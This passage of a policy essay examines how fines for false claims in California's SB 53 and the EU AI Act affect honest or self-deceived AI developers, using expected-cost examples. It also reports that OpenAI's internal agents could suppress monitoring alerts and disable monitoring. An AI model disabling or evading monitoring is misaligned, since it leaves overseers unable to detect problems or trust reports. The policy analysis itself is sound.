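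### Honest errors and sincere mistakes

Large penalties can also make honest developers vague. Suppose a precise, honest claim is worth $100 million to a developer but carries a 1% chance of a mistaken $1.2 billion fine. The expected loss is $12 million, which leaves $88 million. If a vaguer claim is worth $90 million and carries no risk, the honest developer will choose it, and customers will learn less.

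California's SB 53 reduces the risk of penalising honest developers by exempting statements that they make in good faith and that are reasonable in the circumstances. The exemption also gives liars a defence, because the attorney general may have to show what a developer believed or why its belief was unreasonable. Article 101 of the EU AI Act allows fines for negligent as well as intentional infringements, so an honest but careless provider can be fined. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's response, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel or reduce the fine.

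Developers that believe their own false claims are a harder problem. In the signalling models, the signaller knows its own quality, as a car owner usually knows the car. AI developers often know much less about their systems. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure whether a model could work independently for long periods, and it relied on substitute tests when it concluded that GPT-5.3-Codex couldn't. According to the Associated Press, the company also reported that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. A developer whose monitoring has failed in this way may sincerely report that nothing has gone wrong.

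A penalty for lying can't correct such a mistake, and might discourage a developer from looking for it. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance its test environment has a serious flaw. A thorough check would cost $2 million, and fixing a flaw would cost $50 million in delays. Checking therefore costs $17 million on average if the developer fixes whatever it finds. If it doesn't check, it can truthfully say that it knows of no flaw. A law that punishes only deliberate lies gives it no reason to spend the $17 million.

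A negligence standard can give a developer a reason to check for flaws if authorities treat a failure to check as careless. Liability for the harm a flaw causes, whatever the developer believed, can do the same. If an unfixed flaw were certain to cause harm, the check would be worthwhile if the developer would otherwise have to pay more than about $57 million for that harm. California's public nuisance claim against OpenAI is similar because it concerns the danger that the company's testing allegedly created for others, whether or not OpenAI believed its own assurances.
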